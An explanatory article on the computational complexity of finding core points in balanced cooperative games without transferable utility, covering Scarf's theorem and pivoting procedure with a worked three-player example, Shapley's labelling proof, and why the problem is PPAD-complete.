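# The computational complexity of finding core points in balanced games without transferable utility

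## What is a stable point of a balanced game, and what does it mean to compute one?

Cooperative game theory studies people who can make binding agreements in groups. It often asks whether everyone can agree on an arrangement that no group would rather abandon to act alone. Such arrangements form the core of the game. Martínez Mori and Toriello (2026), in *Linear Production Games with Non-transferable Utilities*, trace the idea to work by Gillies in 1959 and regard it as probably the most common notion of stability in operations research.

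Some games have an empty core, meaning that whatever the players agree on, some group could do better by leaving. In *The Core of an N Person Game* (1967), the economist Herbert Scarf gave a condition, balancedness, which guarantees that a stable arrangement exists, but finding one is a separate problem. *Reducibility Among Fractional Stability Problems* (Kintali, Poplawski and colleagues, 2009) proved that this problem is complete for the complexity class PPAD, so nobody knows a fast algorithm for it and few computer scientists expect one.

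### Coalitions, blocking and the core

Let N = {1, …, n} be the set of players. A coalition is any nonempty group S of players, so there are 2ⁿ − 1 coalitions, including N itself. For each coalition S, the set V(S) contains the utility vectors that its members can secure together without outside help. Each vector has one number per member, measuring how well that member fares. Bludov and Musin (2025), in *On Scarf's Theorem for Generalized Cooperative Games*, list the usual technical conditions. V(S) is closed. Players may discard utility, so if V(S) contains a vector, it also contains every vector that is no better for any member. Finally, the vectors in V(S) that give every member at least what they could get alone are bounded.

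In a game with transferable utility (a TU game), the members of each coalition S can produce a total of v(S) and divide it as they like, typically in money. Bludov and Musin give a case where this fails: two people work together, only one of them can receive the payment, and passing a share to the other incurs a bank fee. The fee grows with the amount passed on, so a single total no longer describes what the two can have. Other benefits, such as a shorter commute or a preferred policy, may be impossible to transfer. A game with non-transferable utility (an NTU game) allows for these cases by letting V(S) be any set that meets the conditions above. TU games are the special case in which V(S) consists of all vectors whose entries add up to at most v(S).

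A coalition S blocks a vector x, which has one utility for each player, if V(S) contains a vector y with yᵢ > xᵢ for every member i of S. A core point is a vector in V(N) that no coalition blocks, and the core is the set of all core points.

In work on NTU games, a coalition normally blocks an allocation only if every member strictly gains, and Scarf's theorem uses this definition. Echenique, Goel and Lee (2022), in *Stable allocations in discrete economies*, call this strong blocking and distinguish it from weak blocking, where nobody in the coalition loses and at least one member gains. The choice of definition can change which allocations are stable. In one of their examples, three people trade left and right shoes, and an allocation that no coalition can strongly block can still be weakly blocked.

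### Three players who want to pair up

Players 1, 2 and 3 can form pairs. The pair {1,2} can secure 2 for player 1 and 1 for player 2. The pair {2,3} can secure 2 for player 2 and 1 for player 3, and {3,1} can secure 2 for player 3 and 1 for player 1. A player alone gets 0. Player 1 therefore prefers to pair with player 2, player 2 with player 3, and player 3 with player 1.

Suppose first that the players have no options beyond splitting into pairs and singles. Then every split fails:

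| Split | Utilities of players 1, 2, 3 | Blocking pair | What that pair secures |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2} and 3 alone | (2, 1, 0) | {2,3} | 2 for player 2, 1 for player 3 |
| {2,3} and 1 alone | (0, 2, 1) | {3,1} | 2 for player 3, 1 for player 1 |
| {3,1} and 2 alone | (1, 0, 2) | {1,2} | 2 for player 1, 1 for player 2 |
| everyone alone | (0, 0, 0) | any pair | 2 and 1 |

The player left out is always the favourite partner of the player who gets only 1, so the core is empty. Echenique and colleagues present the same cycle of preferences as a roommate problem, in which three people must pair up or live alone.

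Suppose instead that the three players together can also attain (1,1,1). To block this point, the pair {1,2} would have to give both members more than 1. It can give player 1 a payoff of up to 2, but player 2 gets only 1. The other two pairs fail in the same way, and a player alone can get only 0, so (1,1,1) is a core point. Under weak blocking it would not be in the core, because {1,2} can make player 1 better off while player 2 gets the same payoff.

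### Balanced collections and Scarf's theorem

Whether the three players can attain (1,1,1) depends on the game, and balancedness is the assumption that they can. Its definition uses balanced collections of coalitions, which generalise partitions of the players. A collection is balanced if one can give each coalition a nonnegative weight such that, for every player, the weights of the coalitions containing that player sum to 1. A partition is balanced, with all weights equal to 1. *On Balanced Games Without Side Payments* (Shapley, 1972) gives a less obvious example with four players, in which the coalitions {1,2}, {1,3}, {1,4} and {2,3,4} have weights 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3. In the three-player example, the three pairs form a balanced collection with weight 1/2 each, since every player belongs to two pairs.

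Bludov and Musin, following Danilov, read the weights as shares of time. Each player has one unit of time, a coalition operates only while all its members take part, and the collection is balanced if all the players can use up their time. In the example, each pair would operate half the time.

A game is balanced if, for every balanced collection and every vector u, the players together can attain u whenever each coalition in the collection can attain its own part of u. For a partition, this only requires that the players can do together whatever they can do in separate groups. The condition is stronger for the three pairs. Every pair can secure 1 for each of its two members, so in a balanced game (1,1,1) must belong to V(N). If the players can only split into pairs and singles, they cannot attain (1,1,1), and the game is not balanced.

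The definition uses only the utility levels that *every* coalition in the collection can reach. Each player here spends half a unit of time at utility 2 and half at utility 1, so the level that counts is the lower one, 1, rather than the average, 1.5. Shapley's treatment of economies with trade explains why this is a natural threshold. If each coalition in a balanced collection can trade so that its members get the utilities in u, then each player can be given the weighted average of the bundles they would hold in their various coalitions. These averaged bundles use exactly the goods that all the players own, because each player's weights sum to 1. If utility is quasi-concave, meaning that a mixture of bundles is never worse than the worst of them, every player reaches at least their level in u. Economies of this kind are therefore balanced games. The argument fails for indivisible goods,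 such as houses, because the averaged bundles may contain fractions of them.

"Balanced" has a separate definition for TU games, and Goldberg (2009), in *Balanced set systems*, warns against confusing the two. A TU game is balanced if, for every balanced collection, the weighted sum of the values v(S) is at most v(N). Bludov and Musin note that the two conditions agree when a TU game is rewritten as an NTU game. But their consequences differ considerably. By a theorem of Bondareva and Shapley, a TU game has a nonempty core exactly when it is balanced, and the proof uses linear programming, the efficient solution of systems of linear inequalities. Suppose the three players can divide money and each pair is worth 3 in total. A stable division x must satisfy x₁ + x₂ ≥ 3, x₂ + x₃ ≥ 3 and x₃ + x₁ ≥ 3. Adding these inequalities and halving gives x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 4.5. So the core contains (1.5, 1.5,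 1.5) if the three together can produce 4.5, and is empty if they can produce only less.

Without transfers, the pair {1,2} fails to block u when u₁ ≥ 2 *or* u₂ ≥ 1. A core point must satisfy one such "or" condition for each pair. Three pairs already give eight combinations of inequalities, and linear programming does not handle "or". The method for TU games therefore cannot simply carry over, though this does not prove that the problem is hard.

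Scarf's theorem (1967) states that every balanced NTU game has a nonempty core. Scarf's proof is a search procedure built on a combinatorial result now called Scarf's lemma. Shapley later proved the theorem with a labelling argument on subdivided simplices, and *Linear Duality and Its Nonlinear Extension via Topological Covering Theorems* (Bludov, 2026) derives both the theorem and linear programming duality from one result about covering a ball with closed sets.

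The converse of Scarf's theorem is false. Predtetchinski and Herings (2004), in *A Necessary and Sufficient Condition for the Non-emptiness of the Core*, discuss a counterexample due to Billera. Three players together can secure (1,1,0). Players 1 and 2 can secure a total of 2 and divide it in any way. Every other coalition can secure only 0 for its members. The vector (1,1,0) is in the core, because the pair cannot give both players more than 1 from a total of 2. Yet the game is not balanced. The coalitions {1,2} and {3} partition the players, and the pair can attain (2,0) and player 3 can attain 0, but the three together cannot attain (2,0,0).

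Predtetchinski and Herings give a condition that holds exactly when the core is nonempty. It allows the players in a coalition to have different weights, which depend on the utilities being considered. The condition is of limited use for finding core points, because they construct the weights from a core point when proving that every game with a nonempty core satisfies it.

### What the computer receives

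A set V(S) may contain infinitely many vectors, so anyone who wants to compute a core point must first say how to write the game down. Kintali and colleagues use what may be called the listed form. The input consists of

- the set N of players;
- a list of coalitions, each smaller than N;
- for each coalition on the list, finitely many utility vectors.

A listed coalition can attain a vector if one of its listed vectors gives every member at least as much. A coalition missing from the list can secure 0 for each member. The input does not list V(N), which is defined as the set of all vectors u for which there is a balanced collection where each coalition can attain its members' part of u. Every input is therefore a balanced game and, by Scarf's theorem, has a core point. The task is to output one.

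In this form the three-player example takes three coalitions with one vector each, six utilities in all. Finding out whether u = (1,1,1) belongs to V(N) means looking for weights on the pairs, all of which can attain their part of u:

w₁₂ + w₃₁ = 1, w₁₂ + w₂₃ = 1, w₂₃ + w₃₁ = 1.

The only solution is 1/2 for each. Kintali and colleagues use the same kind of linear program in the general case. Checking for blocking is even easier, since one only has to see whether any listed vector gives every member of its coalition strictly more, and whether any player has less than 0. In the example, (1,1,1) is the only core point, because every other vector in V(N) gives some player less than 1, and that player's admirer, who has less than 2, can always join them in a block.

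Because V(N) comes from balanced collections, the listed form also makes sense for games that are not balanced. Bludov and Musin define the fractional core as the set of vectors that some balanced collection supports and no coalition blocks, and every NTU game has such a vector. In the roommates example, the core is empty but the fractional core contains (1,1,1). No permanent arrangement is stable, but having each pair together half the time gives no pair a reason to leave, provided each player judges the arrangement by their less favoured partner.

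Some solution always has a short description. Given any core point and the balanced collection behind it, we can raise each player's utility to the lowest amount that any of the player's coalitions in the collection offers them. Raising utilities gives no coalition a new reason to block, so the result is still a core point, and each of its entries is a listed number or 0. In the example, that leaves 3³ = 27 vectors to try. With 50 players and three possible values for each, it leaves 3⁵⁰, about 7 × 10²³.

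Instead of listing the powers of every coalition, we can describe them compactly with a formula or program that determines them all. Martínez Mori and Toriello study one such description for public goods. Each player brings resources and assigns a value to each unit of each good, and a table gives the resources needed to produce a unit of each good. A coalition pools its resources and chooses what to produce. For example, suppose two players each have one unit of money, and there are three goods that each cost one unit. Player 1 values them at 1, 0 and 2/3, and player 2 values them at 0, 1 and 2/3. Alone, each player buys their favourite good and gets 1. Together, their best choice is to buy two units of the third good, which gives each of them 4/3.

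With 50 players and three goods, such a game can be described by 203 numbers, but it has more than 10¹⁵ coalitions. Martínez Mori and Toriello call the listed form exponential in size for this reason. Their description is fair when all coalitions matter, but if only pairs matter, a list for 50 players needs at most 1,225 coalitions. The form of the input affects every claim about speed, because computer scientists measure running time against the input's length. A method that is fast relative to the length of a list may be far too slow relative to the length of a formula, and in compact games even checking a proposed core point can be intractable.

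### Polynomial time, search problems and reductions

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if it takes at most a constant times some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube, in steps. Trying all 3ⁿ candidate vectors does not run in polynomial time, because each extra player triples the number of candidates. Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time.

A search problem assigns each input a set of solutions. The solutions must be short, and it must be possible to check in polynomial time whether a proposed answer is one of them. Finding a core point in the listed form meets these requirements, by the linear program and the scan of the list above. It is also total, meaning that every input has a solution. FP is the class of search problems that can be solved in polynomial time.

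NP and co-NP are classes of yes-or-no questions. A question is in NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. For the public-goods games just described, "Does some coalition block this vector?" is in NP, because the coalition and a better vector it can attain prove a "yes". A question is in co-NP if every "no" has a short proof that can be checked in the same way. "Is this attainable vector in the core?" is in co-NP, because the same coalition and better vector prove a "no". A short proof of "yes" is harder to imagine, since it would have to show that no coalition blocks the vector.

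A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time translation of inputs of A into inputs of B, along with a way of turning solutions of B back into solutions of A. For example, the inequalities for the three players with money reduce finding a core point of a TU game to linear programming. Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, so a core point of a TU game with listed coalitions can be too. Reductions can also show that a problem is hard, because if A is hard and reduces to B, then B is hard as well. Kintali and colleagues used reductions this way to show that every problem in PPAD reduces to finding a core point in the listed form, so a polynomial-time algorithm for core points would place all of PPAD in FP.

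## How does Scarf's procedure find a stable point?

The procedure in *The Core of an N Person Game* works with options, each of which pairs a coalition with one utility vector that it can secure. At every stage, the procedure keeps two sets of options. The first describes an arrangement that the players can carry out, though some coalition may block it. The second describes utility levels that no coalition can beat, though the players may be unable to attain them. The two sets differ in a single option, and the procedure changes them in turn until they coincide.

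### Scarf's lemma

The search rests on Scarf's lemma, a theorem about two matrices B and C. Both have m rows, and both have the same number of columns, which is greater than m. There is also a vector b of m nonnegative numbers. Kintali (2008), in *Complexity of Scarf's Lemma and Related Problems*, states the conditions as follows:

- The first m columns of B form an identity matrix, so column i has a 1 in row i and 0 everywhere else.
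- The nonnegative solutions x of the equations Bx = b form a bounded set.
- C satisfies cᵢᵢ ≤ cᵢₖ ≤ cᵢⱼ whenever i and j are different numbers up to m and k is greater than m. In row i, then, column i has the smallest entry, and the other columns among the first m have the largest.

Under these conditions, some set J of m columns has two properties at once:

- J is a *feasible basis*: the equations Bx = b have a nonnegative solution in which every column outside J has weight 0.
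- J is *subordinating*: for every column k there is a row i in which cᵢₖ ≤ cᵢⱼ for all columns j in J.

The first property involves only B and b, and the second involves only C. Finding a set with both properties is difficult, but finding a set with one is easy. For instance, columns 1 to m are a feasible basis, with x = b.

Let uᵢ be the smallest entry in row i among the columns of J. Then J is subordinating exactly when no column of C exceeds u in every row. This resembles the condition that no coalition blocks u.

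### Turning a listed game into matrices

For a game in listed form, each row belongs to a player, so m equals the number of players. Each column belongs to an option. The first m columns stand for the players on their own, and after them comes one column for each utility vector on the list. (One can drop any vector that gives a member less than 0, since that member would rather stay alone.)

B records membership, with a 1 if the row's player belongs to the column's coalition and a 0 otherwise. Every entry of b is 1. C records utilities: a member's entry is what the option gives that player. A player outside the coalition gets a filler, meaning a number larger than any utility on the list, and the fillers in the first m columns are larger still so that the ordering condition holds. For the three players who want to pair up, the matrices are:

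| | 1: {1} | 2: {2} | 3: {3} | 4: {1,2} | 5: {2,3} | 6: {1,3} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, player 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B, player 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B, player 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C, player 1 | 0 | 8 | 9 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| C, player 2 | 9 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| C, player 3 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 2 |

The fillers here are 5, 8 and 9. Only their order matters, because the procedure compares each entry of C only with others in its row (Faenza, He and Sethuraman, 2023, *Scarf's algorithm and stable marriages*). It therefore never compares one player's gain with another's loss, and it would take the same steps if player 1's utilities were 0, 10 and 1,000 instead of 0, 1 and 2, with larger fillers to match.

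Suppose now that J has both properties. Then u, the vector of row minima, is a core point.

The players can attain u because the game is balanced. The equations Bx = b require that, for each player, the weights of the options containing that player sum to 1, so the coalitions with positive weight form a balanced collection. Each of these coalitions can attain its part of u, because uᵢ is a minimum over all of J and so is at most what the coalition's own option gives player i. By the definition of a balanced game, u therefore belongs to V(N).

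The other property, that J is subordinating, rules out blocking. Each player belongs to at least one coalition with positive weight, so uᵢ is no larger than some real utility and lies below all the fillers. For any option with coalition S, there is a row i in which the option's entry is at most uᵢ. Players outside S have fillers as entries, so row i must belong to a member of S, who would gain nothing from the option. The same argument applied to the first m columns shows that nobody gets less than they could get alone.

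The translation reduces finding core points to finding the set J. It adds only one column per player, so the matrices are about as large as the list, and they are too large to use if the list is too long. *Core-Stable Kidney Exchange via Altruistic Donors* (2026) applies the same translation to patients who swap willing but incompatible donors, with a column for every coalition of patients and every nonzero utility vector that its members can attain by swapping among themselves. Such a list can be far too long to write out. The paper uses the lemma to prove that a suitable fractional exchange exists, then rounds the fractions to get actual transplants.

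### The two pivots

Scarf's procedure is a sequence of pivots, each of which replaces one column in a set with another. One kind of pivot applies to feasible bases and the other to subordinating sets. We assume for now that no ties occur, meaning that the entries within each row of C are all different and every column in a feasible basis has a strictly positive weight.

A *feasible pivot* brings a given column into a feasible basis and determines which column must leave. It is the basic step of the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming. The pivot raises the new column's weight from 0 and adjusts the old weights to keep Bx = b. At least one old weight must fall, because otherwise the new weight could grow forever and the set of solutions would be unbounded. The column whose weight reaches 0 first must leave, since raising the new weight further would make that column's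 weight negative. Without ties, the leaving column is unique.

An *ordinal pivot* works in the opposite order, starting with a column that will leave a subordinating set and finding the column that must enter. *Scarf's Algorithm on Arborescence Hypergraphs* (Chandrasekaran, Faenza and colleagues, 2024) describes it in terms of each player's worst column, the one with that player's smallest entry in the set. In a subordinating set, each column is the worst column of exactly one player, because no column of the set can exceed u in every row, so each equals u in at least one row, and there are as many columns as rows.

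The procedure now removes the worst column of some player p from the set. Another column in the set becomes p's worst. This column was already the worst for a different player q, so it now has the smallest entry in both rows p and q. The entering column must have the smallest entry in one of these two rows and exceed the minimum of the remaining columns in every other row.

Only the column that has just left could take over p's row, so the entering column must take over q's row. Among all columns that exceed the remaining minima in every row except q's, the pivot selects the one with the largest entry in q's row. If it selected any other, the column with the largest entry would exceed the new minima in every row, and the set would not be subordinating. This exchange is therefore unique too, and removing the column that has just entered reverses it by bringing back the one that left.

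An ordinal pivot raises the utility level of p, lowers that of q and leaves all other levels unchanged. Both kinds of pivot are quick, because a feasible pivot requires solving a system of linear equations and an ordinal pivot requires only scanning the columns of C.

### The three-player example, step by step

The procedure begins with the feasible basis {1,2,3}, in which each player is alone. The initial subordinating set consists of columns 2 and 3 and the later column with the largest entry in row 1, which is column 5, with an entry of 5. The row minima of {2,3,5} are (5, 0, 0). No column exceeds these minima in every row, but the players cannot attain them, because player 1's level of 5 is a filler value that no coalition can provide.

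Column 5 is the only one in the subordinating set that is missing from the feasible basis, so it enters the basis. With b = (1, 1, 1) this would produce a tie at once. Players 2 and 3 would both give up time alone to work as a pair, and the weights of columns 2 and 3 would reach 0 together. To avoid this, replace b by (1, 1.1, 1.3), as if the three players had slightly different amounts of time. The full run is then:

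| Step | Enters | Leaves | Resulting set | Weights or utility levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting feasible basis | | | {1,2,3} | weights 1, 1.1, 1.3 |
| Starting subordinating set | | | {2,3,5} | levels (5, 0, 0) |
| Feasible pivot | 5 | 2 | {1,3,5} | weights 1, 0.2, 1.1 |
| Ordinal pivot | 6 | 2 | {3,5,6} | levels (1, 2, 0) |
| Feasible pivot | 6 | 3 | {1,5,6} | weights 0.8, 1.1, 0.2 |
| Ordinal pivot | 4 | 3 | {4,5,6} | levels (1, 1, 1) |
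| Feasible pivot | 4 | 1 | {4,5,6} | weights 0.4, 0.7, 0.6 |

The two kinds of pivot alternate. When a column leaves the feasible basis, the next pivot must remove it from the subordinating set, and when a column enters the subordinating set, the next pivot must add it to the feasible basis.

In the first feasible pivot, only player 2 runs out of time, after 1.1 units, and player 3 has 0.2 left, so column 2 leaves. The ordinal pivot then removes column 2 from {2,3,5}, where it was player 2's worst column. Player 2's next smallest entry is the 2 in column 5, which is already player 1's worst column. The entering column must therefore exceed 2 in player 2's row and 0 in player 3's row. Columns 1 and 6 qualify, and column 6 enters because its entry in player 1's row is 1, while column 1's is 0. Player 2's level rises from 0 to 2, and player 1's falls from the unattainable 5 to 1.

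In the second round, column 6 enters the basis, and player 3's time alone is the first to fall to zero. Removing column 3 from the subordinating set raises player 3's level from 0 to 1 and lowers player 2's from 2 to 1.

In the last feasible pivot, column 4, which represents the pair {1,2}, enters the basis {1,5,6}. Player 2 has no spare time, so each unit given to this pair comes out of the pair {2,3}. Player 3 spends the freed time with player 1. Player 1's time alone therefore falls by two units for every unit that column 4 gains. It starts at 0.8, so it reaches zero when column 4 has a weight of 0.4, and column 1 leaves the basis.

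Both sets are now {4,5,6}, so the search ends. Solving the equations for these columns with the original b = (1, 1, 1) gives each pair a weight of 1/2. The row minima are (1, 1, 1), which is the game's only core point.

### Why the search must end

Nothing so far rules out the procedure repeating the same steps forever. Utility levels rise and fall along the way, so no single quantity has to improve at each step. The proof instead relies on counting the ways to continue from each set.

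Kintali presents the argument as a walk on a graph. The graph has one vertex for each feasible basis that contains column 1 and one for each subordinating set that does not. An edge joins a feasible basis F to a subordinating set S if column 1 is the only column of F missing from S. In the example, the walk passes through {1,2,3}, {2,3,5}, {1,3,5}, {3,5,6}, {1,5,6} and {4,5,6}.

Suppose F is not itself subordinating. To find its neighbours, one removes column 1 and completes the remaining m − 1 columns to a subordinating set. If these columns form part of any subordinating set, then by the ordinal pivot they can be completed in exactly two ways, unless F is the starting basis {1, …, m}. In that case only one column completes them, which is why the example had to begin with column 5. Because the feasible pivot is unique, a subordinating set that is not a feasible basis has either two neighbours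 or none.

The start therefore has one neighbour, and every other vertex on the walk has two until a solution appears. The walk arrives by one link and leaves by the other. It could return to an earlier vertex only by a third link, or to the start only by a second, and these do not exist. Since there are finitely many sets of m columns, the walk has to stop, and the only place where it can stop is a set with both properties. (Giving each link a direction, by a rule that Kintali takes from Todd, is what places the problem in PPAD.)

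All this assumes that there are no ties. Faenza and colleagues warn that the procedure may cycle when several columns could leave the feasible basis. The usual remedy is to change b and C very slightly, as in the example. Kintali explains that if the changes are small enough, every feasible basis for the new b is also one for the old b, and every subordinating set for the new C is also one for the old C, so the final set solves the original problem. A rule for choosing among tied columns can also prevent cycles. But according to Faenza and colleagues, the rule known to work in general has to be tailored to the instance and matches none of the standard rules for the simplex method.

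### Which core point does the search reach?

A game may have many core points, and the procedure finds one of them. The search treats player 1 differently from the other players. It begins by giving player 1 an impossibly high utility level and ends when column 1 leaves the feasible basis or enters the subordinating set, so numbering the players differently can change the path. Chandrasekaran and colleagues remove this asymmetry by adding an artificial player 0 who belongs to no coalition except {0}.

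Some core points may be out of reach whatever the numbering. Faenza and colleagues proved this for the stable marriage problem, in which men and women rank each other as partners and a matching is stable if no man and woman would both rather be with each other than with their assigned partners. For every matrix C that represents the preferences correctly in the usual way, any matching that Scarf's procedure can produce gives at least one person the best partner they have in any stable matching. The procedure therefore never produces a stable matching that is a compromise for everybody. In one family of examples, the number of stable matchings grows exponentially with the number of people, but only two of them give anyone their best stable partner, so the procedure can produce at most those two from such matrices.

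### Games with infinitely many options

The procedure needs a finite list of options. For games in which some V(S) is infinite, Scarf's proof works by approximation.

The procedure takes a finite list of vectors from each V(S), spaced closely enough that, for every relevant vector in V(S), some listed vector is worse by at most a small amount ε for each member. It returns a vector u, which belongs to V(N) because the coalitions can attain the listed vectors and the game is balanced. This vector may not be in the core, because a coalition could block it with an unlisted vector. But no coalition can improve on u by more than ε for every member. If one could, some listed vector would also beat u for every member, and the procedure rules that out.

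Repeating this with ever finer lists gives an exact core point in the limit. The vectors u stay within a bounded region, so a subsequence of them converges. Its limit belongs to V(N) because V(N) is closed. If a coalition could block the limit, it could give each of its members strictly more than the limit does. It could then also block vectors u close to the limit using a sufficiently fine list, which the procedure rules out. So no coalition can block the limit, and the limit is a core point.

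This proves that core points exist in continuous games, but no single run of the procedure produces one. A vector that no coalition can beat by more than ε may still be more than ε away from every core point. Finer lists also take more computation. Two players dividing one unit of money in steps of a hundredth have 101 options, while five players have 4,598,126.

*A Path Following Procedure for Finding a Point in the Core* (Van der Heyden, 1980) avoids the lists by working with the sets V(S) in their original form. The method follows a finite sequence of paths, which may be curved, but a step along a curve is no longer a simple exchange of columns.

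### Shapley's proof by labels

Shapley used geometry instead of matrices. He divided a simplex with one corner for each player (a triangle for three players, a tetrahedron for four) into small simplices, or cells. From each vertex of a cell, he followed the line along which all players' utilities rise equally, and labelled the vertex with a coalition that can still attain its members' utilities furthest along that line. A generalisation of Sperner's lemma, a result about labelled triangulations, guarantees a cell whose labels form a balanced collection. As the divisions become finer, such cells close in on a point where every coalition in the collection can just attain its part of the utility vector and no coalition can do better. Because the game is balanced, this vector is in V(N).

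The proof also gives a search method, which moves from cell to cell through shared faces. Shapley considered his version easier to follow than Scarf's, though he credited Scarf with breaking new ground in what he called "ordinal programming". He also noted that his method can miss solutions. Each ordering of the players gives its own path, so n players give n! paths, which may lead to different solutions. But if vertices with a single label surround a balanced cell, no path from outside can reach it, so finding every solution requires an exhaustive search of the cells.

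### How long can the path be?

Each pivot is fast, so the running time depends on the number of pivots. The proof that the search ends gives only a very weak bound on this number, because it shows only that no set occurs twice in the same role. The example has 20 sets of three columns. With 50 players and one option for every pair, there are 1,275 columns and about 10⁹⁰ ways to choose 50 of them.

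The path can be exponentially long. In *Scarf oiks*, Edmonds, Gaubert and Gurvich (2010) constructed examples in which the number of pivots grows exponentially with the dimension d, although each example has only 2d elements, which correspond to the columns. (An oik is a family of equal-sized sets in which any set with one element removed can be completed in an even number of ways. This is an abstract version of the exchange property behind the pivots.) They also showed that Scarf's procedure is an instance of the Lemke–Howson algorithm, a 1964 method for finding Nash equilibria in two-player games. Shapley's method descends from the same algorithm.

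The examples in *Scarf oiks* concern these abstract families, not a particular game among coalitions. For core points, Kintali and colleagues quote a textbook chapter by Jain and Mahdian, according to which Scarf's algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. Paths can be much shorter on favourable inputs. Faenza and colleagues proved a polynomial bound for stable marriage, and the algorithm has also performed well in experiments on some matching markets.

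The exponential examples do not depend on any unproved assumption about complexity classes. Without ties, the path is fully determined, so a cleverer choice of pivots cannot shorten it. However, these examples concern only Scarf's procedure, and do not rule out a faster method for finding core points in every balanced game. Faenza and colleagues note that in some cases where Scarf's path is exponentially long, another method can find the same solution in polynomial time.

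## Why can a problem that always has an answer still be hard?

Scarf's procedure can follow exponentially long paths, but another method might find core points faster. Computer scientists usually argue that no method is fast on every input by showing that a problem is NP-hard, meaning that every problem in NP reduces to it. This approach almost certainly fails for core points, because a balanced game always has one.

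### Why NP-hardness is the wrong yardstick

The standard example of an NP-hard problem is satisfiability, or SAT. The task is to find true-or-false values for the variables in a logical formula that make the formula true, or to report that none exist. The corresponding question for balanced games, whether a given game has a core point, is trivial because the answer is always yes.

Total search problems whose solutions are short and quick to check form a class called TFNP. In 1991 Megiddo and Papadimitriou proved that if any problem in TFNP were NP-hard, NP would equal co-NP. To see why, suppose that SAT reduced to finding core points, and take a formula that no values satisfy. The reduction turns this formula into a balanced game, which has some core point u. Anyone could repeat the reduction, check that u is a core point of the game, and check that u translates back into values that do not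 satisfy the formula. If the reduction is correct, this can happen only when no values satisfy the formula, so u would be a short proof that none do.

Every unsatisfiable formula would then have a short proof that a computer could check quickly, so NP would equal co-NP. Most complexity theorists doubt this, because the obvious way to show that a formula with n variables is unsatisfiable is to rule out all 2ⁿ combinations of values. *TFNP in the Random Oracle Model* (Fleming, Göös and colleagues, 2026) gives the theorem as the reason that evidence that total problems are hard has to come from elsewhere.

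The theorem applies only when a solution is guaranteed to exist. If players may randomise, every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, a choice of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. But as *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) notes, many yes-or-no questions about these equilibria are NP-hard. One example is whether some equilibrium gives every player at least a given payoff.

TFNP as a whole has no known complete problem, so in 1994 Papadimitriou divided it into classes by the argument that proves a solution exists. One class rests on the pigeonhole principle, and another on the fact that a finite search cannot improve forever. PPAD rests on the argument behind Scarf's procedure, that a path that has a start and never branches or merges must also have an end.

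### End of the Line

The problem that defines PPAD is called End of the Line. Its input is two circuits, S for "successor" and P for "predecessor", each of which maps n-bit strings to n-bit strings. The circuits describe a directed graph with 2ⁿ nodes, one for each string. An edge runs from x to y if x and y are different, S(x) = y and P(y) = x. Each node therefore has at most one edge leaving it and at most one entering it. The string of n zeros is a known source, which means that an edge leaves it and none enters. The task is to find any other node with exactly one edge, which can be either the end of a line or the start of another line.

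The following graph has n = 3. A node that appears as its own successor or predecessor has no edge on that side.

| Node x | S(x) | P(x) | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 101 | 000 | known source |
| 001 | 100 | 001 | start of a second line |
| 010 | 010 | 110 | end of the first line |
| 011 | 110 | 101 | inside the first line |
| 100 | 100 | 001 | end of the second line |
| 101 | 011 | 000 | inside the first line |
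| 110 | 010 | 011 | inside the first line |
| 111 | 111 | 111 | isolated |

The first line runs 000 → 101 → 011 → 110 → 010, so 010 is a solution. The two ends of the other line, 001 and 100, are also solutions. An algorithm may output any of the three, and it need not follow the line from the source.

A solution always exists because the line from the source must end, just as Scarf's search must. Counting also proves this. Every line has two ends, so the number of nodes with exactly one edge is even, and the source cannot be the only such node. This is the "parity argument" in PPAD's full name, *polynomial parity argument on directed graphs*.

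We can read the solutions off a table of eight rows when n = 3, but the table would have about 1.3 × 10³⁰ rows when n = 100. The two circuits may still contain only a few thousand gates. If the line passes through most of the nodes, a computer that takes a billion steps per second would need about 40 trillion years to follow it to the end.

The problem can be easy even when the line is long. Suppose S adds 1 to a binary number, P subtracts 1, and both stop at the limits. The line then visits all 2ⁿ nodes, but it is clear from the circuits that it ends at 111…1. In a hard instance, it must also be hard to work out from the circuits where the lines end.

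### PPAD and its complete problems

PPAD is the class of total search problems that reduce to End of the Line. A problem is PPAD-complete if it is in PPAD and every problem in PPAD reduces to it.

Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a continuous function from a cube to itself leaves some point unmoved, and a computer can look for a point that the function moves only very slightly. Papadimitriou showed that a discrete version of finding Brouwer fixed points is PPAD-complete. The complexity of finding a Nash equilibrium remained open for more than a decade. Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues (2022), in *PURE-CIRCUIT*, credit two teams with proving that problem PPAD-complete: Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, and Chen, Deng and Teng. Kintali and colleagues built on the two teams' methods to add finding core points of listed games to the class.

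A polynomial-time algorithm for any one of these problems would give one for all of them and place PPAD in FP. But a fast algorithm for finding core points would not settle P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Nobody knows how to reduce SAT to a problem in PPAD, and by the theorem of Megiddo and Papadimitriou, such a reduction could exist only if NP equals co-NP.

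If P equals NP, then PPAD lies in FP, because a computer could build a solution bit by bit, checking at each step whether some solution begins with the bits chosen so far. So a proof that PPAD does *not* lie in FP would also prove that P differs from NP. P versus NP was still unsolved on 28 November 2026, according to The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026). The existing evidence that PPAD is hard therefore either applies only to restricted kinds of algorithms or relies on unproved assumptions.

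### Counting queries

Suppose an algorithm for End of the Line cannot look inside the circuits and can only name a node and learn its successor and predecessor. An opponent makes up the answers along the way. If the algorithm queries the current end of the line, the opponent extends the line to a node that has not come up before. If it queries any other new node, the opponent declares that node isolated.

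After q queries, at most q + 1 nodes have appeared. As long as one node has not appeared, any answer the algorithm returns could be wrong. If it returns the current end of the line, the opponent can add the unseen node to the line, and if it returns the unseen node, the opponent can declare that node isolated. A deterministic algorithm therefore needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 queries in the worst case. In a graph with three-bit names, it may have to query seven of the eight nodes.

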